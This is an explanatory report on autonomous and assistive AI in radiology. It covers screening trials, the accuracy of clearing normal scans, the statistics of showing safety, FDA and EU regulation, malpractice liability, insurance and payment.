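Every study used two radiologists without AI as the comparison, but the software, the thresholds and the women screened differed, so small differences between the rows mean little. The difference in recalls between PRAIM and AITIC is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation for it is that PRAIM's radiologists saw an alert only after they had judged a mammogram to be clear, and only for the most suspicious 1.5 percent.

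### Who decides on recalls

England began a larger trial, EDITH, on November 23, 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million. In the trial, 660,000 women at about 30 centers will have standard double reading, AI as the second reader, or sorting by AI, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The organizers will randomly assign each center one of several AI tools, so the results won't depend on a single product as MASAI's did. To count as better, an AI arrangement has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

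EDITH will not test letting AI clear mammograms on its own. At least one person will look at every image, and at least two will take part in the final decision. Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final results, said in ecancer's report that the trial doesn't support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still had to read each mammogram. Fredrik Strand, the senior author of ScreenTrustCAD, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads." The two statements are compatible because AI can take over one reading of a mammogram while a radiologist still does another.

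AI can also create work in screening by selecting women for extra scans, each of which needs reading. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI selected women with clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer for an MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who had the MRI.

In MASAI and PRAIM, AI changed how many radiologists read a mammogram or what they looked at again, but they still decided whom to recall. In MASAI, roughly 12 percent of women had a score high enough for a second reader, yet radiologists recalled only about 2 percent of all women, so they must have cleared most of the mammograms the AI rated as most suspicious. The case for keeping a radiologist is much stronger for these mammograms than for those the AI rates as normal, where PRAIM's readers read mammograms from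 more than 7,000 women for each cancer they found.

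## Where does AI read scans with no radiologist, and how is that shown to be safe?

Outside breast screening, AI reads some images that no doctor looks at. It screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, signs off normal chest X-rays in parts of Europe, and checks photographs of the retina in people with diabetes. Each task is narrow, and patients the AI flags go on to a doctor or a further test. Usually nobody rechecks the patients it clears, so showing that it is safe mainly means measuring how often it wrongly clears someone.

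### Tuberculosis screening

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended letting computer-aided detection (CAD) software read tuberculosis X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both screening and sorting patients who come in with symptoms. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) lists the recommendation as maintained.

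WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how the expert panel reached this view. The panel reviewed three independent evaluations of three programs, without knowing the brands. The evaluators used X-rays that developers could not obtain for training. They set each program's threshold so that it caught 90 percent of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. Results varied considerably between places for both software and people, but the two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. The panel added that the human readers in these studies were probably better than those in many clinics, where general practitioners without radiology training often read the X-rays.

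A sensitivity of 90 percent sounds low for a program working alone. Suppose a team screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, with a program that has 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also flags 2,970 people without the disease. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) repeats WHO's reminder that everyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before starting treatment. That laboratory test rules out the false alarms, but no later step finds the 10 people the program missed.

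According to the same statement, six products now meet WHO's standard, after a Geneva foundation tested them on its own platform. WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15.

Human readers have the clear advantage that they can also spot lung diseases other than tuberculosis. The WHO panel had no evidence on whether the software could do this, so a patient with lung cancer might be told only that there is no sign of tuberculosis. This matters more for someone who comes to a clinic with a cough than for someone who feels well and is invited to a screening, which is partly why WHO assessed the two uses separately.

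### When IDx-DR must refuse

A neural network computes a score for any image it receives, even a blurred one. The FDA therefore asks makers of autonomous tools to show that the software will reject images it can't read reliably. Mousa lists the conditions for using IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease. The patient must be an adult who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy, the retinal damage the software looks for. The software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels each, centered on the macula, the part of the retina used for sharp vision. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the image, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye care professional.

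These rules restrict the software to the kinds of patients and images for which its accuracy is known. They also limit how much work it saves, because every patient it rejects goes to a specialist. A tool that rejected half of all patients could be highly accurate on the rest and still be of little use to a busy clinic.

### How selective reading works

Most proposals for radiology would have AI clear only some scans, which is called selective reading. The model scores each scan for how likely it is to be abnormal. If the score is below a threshold, the software issues a normal report and no radiologist reads the scan. The rest go to a radiologist, who reads them as usual. Raising the threshold clears more scans but misses more disease.

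ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks a chest X-ray for 75 abnormalities, writes a report if it finds none, and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. It was the first autonomous imaging AI with a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in Europe. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99 percent sensitivity and "no clinically relevant errors." At that sensitivity, ChestLink cleared some abnormal X-rays, so the claim of no relevant errors depends on who decided that those abnormalities were unimportant.

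Oxipit (2022) reported that in a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, its ChestLink software had a sensitivity of 99.8 percent, cleared 36.4 percent of normal X-rays and missed no critical findings. The company has since said that the software reports up to 80 percent of routine healthy X-rays at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania (Oxipit dates this to June 2025). That is more than twice the Finnish share, but it is an improvement only if the software clears few abnormal X-rays. Hospitals don't have to let certified software work without a radiologist. In a pilot at Norway's Vestre Viken hospital trust, Oxipit says, ChestLink produces preliminary reports for radiologists.

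A single threshold works well if the AI is most reliable at low scores, but that has to be checked. In 2023 Google DeepMind and Google Research published CoDoC, a system that learned when to defer to a doctor. It used the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case, but not the image, to work out at which scores the AI's answer was the better one to use. If the AI had been right on 70 percent of past scans with scores around 0.5, and doctors on 85 percent of the same scans, CoDoC would send new scans with such scores to a doctor. In simulations on past British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25 percent compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66 percent. The handover index in Radiology's Last Exam now measures a similar ability in chatbots.

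The amount of work AI saves varies a lot with the task. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, eye doctors had to look at only 7 to 17 percent of 6,904 retinal images, depending on the disease. The savings were smaller for prostate MRI. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* had the AI decide the cases it was most certain about. This cut radiologists' workload by 20 percent at one center and 10 percent at another, but only if the researchers accepted a loss of up to 10 percentage points in specificity. With a limit of 5 points, the benefit was no longer statistically significant at any of the three centers.

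### Normal chest X-rays in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on clearing chest X-rays comes from two Danish studies. In the first, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a commercial AI on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. They checked its results against the readings of three chest radiologists, who had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal.

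The AI cleared 130 X-rays, 120 of them normal and 10 abnormal. It cleared only one of the 617 patients with a critical abnormality. The original radiology reports did much worse, missing 28 percent of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5 percent of the critical ones.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the AI flagged 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays, and any reader who flags that many will miss few abnormal ones. The AI did have some skill at picking out normal X-rays, since it missed only 0.9 percent of the abnormal ones, and flagging the same number at random would have missed about 8 percent. But it would have removed only about one X-ray in 12 from the worklist.

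The second study tested how far the threshold could move. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how the team adapted a commercial tool to score 1,961 X-rays. Two chest radiologists had labeled 730 of them "unremarkable," a category that included minor findings of no importance as well as completely normal lungs. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the share cleared at three thresholds, which works out to roughly these numbers:

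| Sensitivity the threshold was set for | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | 1 of 1,231 | 9% |
| 99% | 344 of 730 | 12 of 1,231 | 18% |
| 98% | 385 of 730 | 25 of 1,231 | 21% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second clears another 165 unremarkable X-rays but adds 11 misses, a ratio of 15 to 1. Moving to the third clears only 41 more and adds about 13 misses, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Most hospitals would presumably stop at the second threshold or before it.

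The team also compared the severity of the AI's mistakes with that of radiologists' mistakes. The original reports missed 158 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2 percent, so the researchers set the AI to miss the same number. A chest radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the original report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked the patient's file to see whether someone had acted on the finding, or asked for follow-up imaging. According to HCPLive, 2.2 percent of the AI's results were critical misses, compared with 1.1 percent of the radiologists'. Less serious but still significant misses made up 4.1 percent of the AI's results and 3.6 percent of the radiologists', a difference that could be due to chance.

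Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks the likely reason is that radiologists take the patient's situation into account. An AI working alone therefore has to be more sensitive than the radiologist it replaces, because at equal sensitivity it would do more harm. At the three stricter thresholds in the table, the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports. But one 67-year-old woman had a tumor that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The AI would have cleared her at the 98 percent threshold, but not at 99 percent.

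Even a correctly cleared X-ray may not rule out disease. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. It also notes that "normal" has no agreed definition. Old scars may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but worth a second look in a 25-year-old, and a company that counts more such findings as normal can report a larger saving.

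### A year of silent testing in Britain

Both Danish studies used X-rays taken in January 2020. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model at five British hospital sites for 12 months. The model ran in the background while radiologists reported as usual. It analyzed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 (about 20 percent) as normal.

The reports differed from the AI's results on roughly 750 of those 12,422. Experts reviewed these differences and found that 412 were labeling errors by the program that turned reports into labels. Of the rest, 31 were clinically significant misses, mostly of abnormalities that were faint or hidden behind other structures.

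Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05 percent, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. Among the patients the AI cleared, the only ones it could wrongly reassure, the rate was 0.25 percent, or one in 400. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, an earlier study of 14,057 outpatients, found a similar rate. The AI correctly cleared about 20 percent of the X-rays and missed significant findings in 0.06 percent of all patients, which is about one in 350 of those it cleared. None of these misses was critical.

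As in the Northwell aneurysm study, the British count leaves out abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologists missed. But patients with those abnormalities would be no worse off under AI reporting than they are today.

### How many cases it takes to show safety

A developer might test a model on scans from *n* patients with a disease and find that it misses none. The true miss rate is still probably above zero. If it is *m*, the chance of getting through all *n* patients without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a miss rate as ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the one for which

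(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is very close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*. After 300 diseased patients without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such patients without a miss.

All 3,000 patients must have the disease. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, a study would have to scan 600,000 people to include that many, and then follow all of them to find out who was ill. Collecting known cases from hospital archives is far cheaper, but someone has already diagnosed those patients, so the faintest cases may be missing.

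It is also hard to get through 3,000 patients without a miss. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 percent would do so only one time in 20, and even one with a rate of 0.02 percent would miss at least one patient almost half the time. The 3,000 also have to resemble the patients the hospital will use the model on. For a product that checks for 75 abnormalities, testing each one separately would take 225,000 cases.

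No study here comes near that. In the first Danish study, the AI missed one of 617 critical X-rays, so its true miss rate could have been as high as 0.9 percent. But radiologists missed 6.5 percent in their reports, so the study was large enough to show that the AI, at this cautious threshold, missed fewer critical cases than radiologists did. The number of cases needed depends on the standard. Requiring a miss rate below 0.1 percent would hold AI to a standard that radiologists don't meet, and it seems more reasonable to require clearly fewer serious misses than in current practice. A stricter standard could still be justified for software used at many hospitals, because one fault would affect all of them.

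Accuracy is a poor substitute for either standard. If 0.5 percent of patients have a disease, a program that calls every scan normal is right 99.5 percent of the time but misses every patient who has it.

### Katz, Lubarsky and 99.97 percent

This arithmetic is relevant to a dispute that began in New York on March 25, 2026. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. His proposal was selective reading. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read scans first, particularly mammograms, and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones.

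David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, supported him, saying that for women not at high risk, a negative AI result is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000." Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that Lubarsky later complained that people had misrepresented him, and reworded his claim to say that on essentially negative scans of low-risk patients, AI is right 99.97 percent of the time, "as good as a radiologist."

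Both versions are the same number, which describes only the women the AI cleared, not the share of cancers it catches. A simulation in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much this matters. It used an open model called Mirai to clear different shares of 114,229 past screening mammograms from one American center, where 864 of the women had a cancer diagnosis within a year.

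| Share cleared by AI | Cancers among the cleared | Of these, found by radiologists | Cleared women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 99.97% |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 99.88% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 99.74% |
| 100% | 864 | 716 | 99.24% |

In the last row, nobody reads any mammograms, and clearing every woman is still right for more than 99 percent of them. If the AI cleared 75 percent of women, it would be right about 99.74 percent of those it cleared but would miss a quarter of all the cancers. Mirai reached Lubarsky's 99.97 percent only when it cleared about one mammogram in ten, too few for a hospital to replace many radiologists.

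Westchester uses its own system, which may be much better than Mirai. If 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and an AI clears 9,000 of the women with three errors per 10,000 cleared, it misses about 3 of the 50 cancers, which would be excellent. But a much weaker system could also produce Lubarsky's figure, so a hospital would also need to know what share of mammograms the AI clears.

The second half of Lubarsky's claim, that AI does as well as a radiologist on these scans, is plausible. In Bernstein's data, radiologists' negative results were wrong about 14 times in 10,000, though some of the women were at high risk. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a UCLA study of more than 30,000 mammograms in which a commercial AI's negative results were about as reliable as radiologists'. The AI also raised more false alarms, which radiologists would have to check under Katz's plan.

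Bernstein and colleagues also considered that radiologists might find some cancers they now miss if they had fewer mammograms to read and a larger share of those showed cancer. If radiologists found 30 percent of these missed cancers, a figure assumed for illustration, AI could clear 36 percent of mammograms with no net drop in the number of cancers found.

### The radiologists' reply

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death." Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that finding an abnormality is only part of the job. A radiologist also has to decide what it means for the patient and answer for that decision. Seth expects autonomous reading to become viable, but only after it has been validated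 in varied hospitals and there are clear rules about who is responsible for errors.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. According to his figures in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, radiologists' pay is less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion budget, and the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, or less than 8 percent of the expected deficit. That is still a lot of money for a public hospital system, but selective reading would save only a fraction of it.

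The evidence on chest X-rays counts against Suhail's prediction, since AI set to cautious thresholds missed fewer critical findings than ordinary reporting did. Katz's claim goes too far in the other direction. The trials cover mammograms and chest X-rays, which radiologists read quickly, and AI could safely clear perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the X-rays in the chest trials. None of this evidence supports leaving an abdominal CT or a brain MRI unread by a radiologist.

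### When the alternative is no reading

Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital system with little money to spare, said on the same panel that replacing radiologists with AI "would be a game-changer" for an institution like hers. Her point differs from a large system's case for cutting costs, because if a hospital can't get a radiologist, the fair comparison is between AI and a late reading or none at all.

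WHO relied on this argument for tuberculosis. Suppose a district X-rays 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and its only radiologist has time to read 2,000 of the images. Even a radiologist who never missed a case would find only about 20 of the 100. Software with 90 percent sensitivity would find about 90, because it could read all 10,000 images. Software much less accurate than the radiologist could therefore still find far more cases, provided the laboratory has the capacity to test everyone it flags.

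The argument is weaker in New York, which has radiologists, though they are expensive. Seth warns that using AI to expand access could lower the standard of care. A poor hospital that replaced its radiologists to save money could end up with worse readings than a rich one nearby, depending on whether its patients now get prompt readings from a radiologist.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report. If these were all chest X-rays like the ones in the silent trial, AI could clear about 65,000 of them within minutes, and radiologists would get to the others sooner. But about 160 of the cleared patients would have a clinically significant abnormality. Storey and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead move the cleared X-rays to the back of the queue without signing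 them off. Those 160 patients would wait longer, but a radiologist would still read their X-rays.

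## How do law, liability and payment keep a doctor signing the report?

Mitchell Katz said that his hospitals could replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. No single American rule requires a radiologist to read every scan, but a hospital could satisfy one legal or financial requirement and still be stopped by another. The FDA decides which uses companies may sell a program for, and state licensing laws allow only licensed people to practice medicine. Courts decide who pays for a missed cancer, insurers choose which of those payments to cover, and Medicare decides whether to pay for a reading.

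Mammography, Katz's main example, also has its own federal law. Rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram and the report to name that physician. Even an AI that never missed a cancer could not replace the physician until those rules changed.

### How the FDA classifies radiology AI

The FDA regulates a program according to what its maker says it is for, so the same network could fall into different categories depending on what it shows the doctor.

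| Category | What the software does | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves suspected emergencies up the worklist | That it is accurate and gets urgent scans reviewed sooner |
| Detection | Marks suspicious spots | That readers do better with it than without it |
| Diagnosis | Scores a spot the radiologist has selected | That readers do better with it than without it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks spots and scores them | That readers do better with it than without it |
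| Autonomous | Gives a result that no doctor checks | That it is accurate alone and rejects unsuitable images |

Most makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorized through 2025 took this route. If no comparable product exists, the maker can file a "De Novo" request. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains that if the FDA grants the request, later products can use the new device as their point of comparison. The first autonomous tool for a given task therefore faces the most work.

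In December 2025 the FDA's list included 1,039 radiology tools, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. By September 2026 it included about 1,230, or 76 percent of the list's 1,614 entries (IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026)). Very few of these tools are allowed to work without a doctor. Mousa says autonomous tools face a higher bar because, with no doctor reading the scans, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

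### The petition to skip FDA review

In 2020 the FDA made some detection software, including programs for mammograms and lung nodules, easier to clear by moving it into class II, the agency's middle tier of risk (Ridley, in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*).

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let makers that already had a clearance sell new triage, detection and diagnosis products without FDA review. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai argued that an "innovation gap" had opened because companies offered less in the United States than in Europe. The petition would not have let AI read alone. Makers could have sold the exempt products only to sites that trained their users, and those users had to be able to interpret the images without the software.

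The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had looked at several years of successful applications for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies with earlier clearances, so experience with one product evidently did not guarantee good testing of the next.

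The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a program became less safe. For example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy.

This is a good argument for testing software before hospitals buy it. But assistive tools are held to a lower standard because a doctor reads every scan, yet the FDA doesn't expect that doctor to notice when a tool goes wrong. Both positions make sense if the doctor's own reading limits the harm from a bad tool even when the doctor doesn't realize the tool is bad. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it limits the harm less than regulators assume.

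### Changing a cleared model

A model that is never retrained may lose accuracy as hospitals replace their scanners. But retraining has normally meant applying for a new clearance, according to Mousa, so products on the market lag behind the best available models.

The FDA's alternative, which it recommended to Harrison.ai, is a predetermined change control plan. The maker says in its original application what it intends to change and how it will test the result. Suppose the maker of a lung nodule detector plans to retrain it every year, and promises to release the new version only if sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 set-aside scans are at least as high as before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't have to apply again before releasing a version that passes the test. Teaching the model to detect broken ribs would fall outside the plan and need a new application. In June 2026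 the FDA (2026) created a class II category for radiology software that takes measurements and comes with such a plan.

Programs that draft whole reports are the newest test of these categories. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in November that the FDA had admitted the company's drafting software to its faster review program, which already included Aidoc's First Read.

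### Europe's device rules and the AI Act

In the European Union, an independent organization called a notified body must check all but the lowest-risk medical devices before they can carry the CE mark. Diagnostic software goes into a higher class, with stricter checks, if a wrong result could cause serious harm. These rules don't require a doctor to read each image, so ChestLink could get a certificate to report normal chest X-rays on its own.

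According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), breast screening followed in September 2026, when Vara received a certificate for its software, which radiologists had used in Germany's PRAIM study. The certificate lets the software report normal screening examinations in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that industry groups wanted medical devices to follow only the device rules, but lawmakers kept AI medical devices in the Act's high-risk category as well. Only a few devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside that category.

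Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk, autonomy and use, and the article does not require a doctor to approve each result. A hospital could argue that it provides enough oversight if radiologists audit a sample of the X-rays the software cleared and can switch the software off, though regulators may disagree. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

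### Who is liable for a wrong reading

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The two countries decide whether there was a breach in different ways, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

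Radiologists have reason to worry about malpractice suits over diagnostic errors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3 percent of claims in radiology involve such an error, compared with 27.6 percent in other specialties. The average payment in radiology cases was $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

If the AI is wrong and the radiologist signs the report, the radiologist is the obvious person to sue. The court will ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist could have made the same mistake, and the fact that the software also missed it is at best a partial defense. The patient can also sue the maker, but would have to show that the product was defective. That may be difficult if the maker disclosed that the model misses 10 percent of cases and this was one of them.

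If a radiologist dismisses a tumor that the AI correctly flagged, the patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of the flag, and the radiologist has to explain the decision.

If no doctor read the scan, there is no reading to compare with a careful radiologist's. A patient would probably sue the hospital for relying on the software, the maker for the error, or both. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) quotes the American Medical Association's policy that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance. The policy is not law, but Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, already does something similar. It promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's errors, provided they followed the FDA label exactly (Mousa).

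### What mock jurors thought of a missed finding

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how AI affects a jury's view of a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. Each person read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

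| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI correctly flagged the problem, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants also learned how rarely it missed anything.

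When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the flag no longer had any effect in the brain bleed case. Telling them the error rates made less difference in the cancer case, and with roughly 135 people per version, those smaller changes could be due to chance.

With many real screening tools, more than 50 percent of flags are false. In the opening example of 10,000 women, 93 percent were false, which should help a radiologist's defense. But the patient's lawyer could answer that the same AI catches 90 percent of cancers, and the experiment didn't test how jurors would weigh the two figures. Real jurors also hear from experts and discuss the case before they decide.

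If real juries react similarly, radiologists have a reason to accept flags they don't believe. A radiologist in that screening program has to dismiss most of the 696 false alarms, or the program would recall far too many women. But a woman is much more likely to sue if the radiologist dismissed one of the 54 correct flags than if she was recalled for nothing. Fear of liability may therefore keep radiologists in charge of the report while making it harder for them to correct the AI, which is what they are supposed to be there to do.

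Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with the same hypothetical case. When the radiologist reviewed the scan once, nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist reviewed it twice. This gives radiologists a legal reason, besides the medical ones, to read a scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterward.

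Disagreeing with AI can also count against doctors outside radiology and outside the United States. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults and 248 German doctors, among others, to judge a doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose that harmed a patient. The Americans rated how reasonable the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. A standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. A nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. For both doses, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points. Among German doctors, who play the larger role in their country's courts, it raised the rating of the nonstandard dose by about 0.75 points, but the difference for the standard dose was not statistically significant.

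Radiologists' fear of liability may ease as they gain experience with AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British study of chest X-ray AI, found that liability was radiologists' main ethical and legal concern before they started using the software. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable doing so.

### What insurers exclude

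Mousa describes malpractice insurers as reluctant to cover autonomous AI and quotes a clause that limits coverage to readings a physician has reviewed, but names no insurer that uses it. The clearest exclusion is from Medical Protection, a British organization that defends its member doctors against claims. Its *New policy* (2025) says it will help with cases involving AI only if "a human remains as the decision maker." The policy excludes fully autonomous systems and claims arising from software defects. A member who let ChestLink sign off X-rays on its own would probably get no help if a patient sued. NHS hospitals have separate state-backed cover for negligence, so the exclusion matters mostly for private work.

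American malpractice insurers differ on AI. In October 2025 the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said it had no exclusion for AI and would defend a physician if AI had played a part in a claim. Some other insurers were adding special AI coverage for practices that rely heavily on it (Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025)). A promise to defend a physician leaves it unclear who is covered when no physician read the scan.

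Other AI exclusions are less relevant than they look. Mousa mentions Berkley's "Absolute AI Exclusion" in discussing malpractice, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the company wrote it for other kinds of policy, such as those covering directors and officers. The article also describes three optional clauses that remove injuries caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. These might affect software that writes reports, but probably not a program that only scores images. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the clauses, and no leading court case shows how judges will interpret them.

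### What Medicare pays for

In the United States, payment for a scan has two parts. The technical part covers the machine, staff and supplies, and the professional part covers a physician's interpretation and written report. Because a licensed physician must do the final read, a hospital that replaces the radiologist with AI loses the professional part.

Suppose, for illustration, that the professional fee is $40, a radiologist costs $30 per scan and the AI costs $3. A hospital that uses both keeps $7. If it lets the AI read alone, it saves $30 but loses the $40 fee, leaving it $3 out of pocket even if the AI is perfect. A hospital with a fixed annual budget would save the $30 without losing a fee, so one would expect such hospitals to adopt autonomous reading first. ChestLink's use at a public clinic in Lithuania fits this pattern, although Europe's device rules could explain it equally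 well.

Medicare pays separately for some AI, including software that analyzes and reports a retinal examination by itself, which has had its own American billing code since 2021. Under another code, Medicare pays for software that uses a heart CT to estimate blood flow through narrowed arteries, which a radiologist can't measure by eye. Software that only helps a radiologist read faster usually earns no extra fee, so the time it saves has to cover its cost. Health Imaging's *FDA has approved over 1,000 clinical AI applications* described payment for radiology AI as lagging in early 2025.

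Getting a permanent billing code is slow. A letter to the FDA from the American College of Radiology (2026) lists the requirements, which include published clinical evidence, widespread use and, where the law requires it, FDA clearance. A tool may struggle to reach widespread use while nobody pays for it. The college adds that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, so small practices may not be able to afford the checks that could reveal a hidden failure.

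### Safety rule or professional protection?

Of these rules, the FDA's review has the strongest case as a response to real risks. The agency found weak testing in every application it examined, and models can lose accuracy in ways that a doctor reading one scan at a time won't see. The petition the FDA refused would still have left radiologists reading every scan, so the refusal did little to protect their jobs.

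Professional interests are easier to see in the rules about who may read scans. The American Medical Association wants a "qualified human" involved in most medical decisions, which it defines as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The definition doesn't require the physician to make the result more accurate. Tyroch's resolution, submitted to a section of the association in March 2026, goes further by calling for model laws that say AI will not replace physicians in prescribing or managing care and that bar independent licenses for AI "providers." It responds to efforts such as H.R. 238, a bill in Congress about letting AI prescribe drugs, and a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. Neither concerns radiology, but a state that licensed AI to practice medicine would remove one obstacle to AI reading scans on its own.

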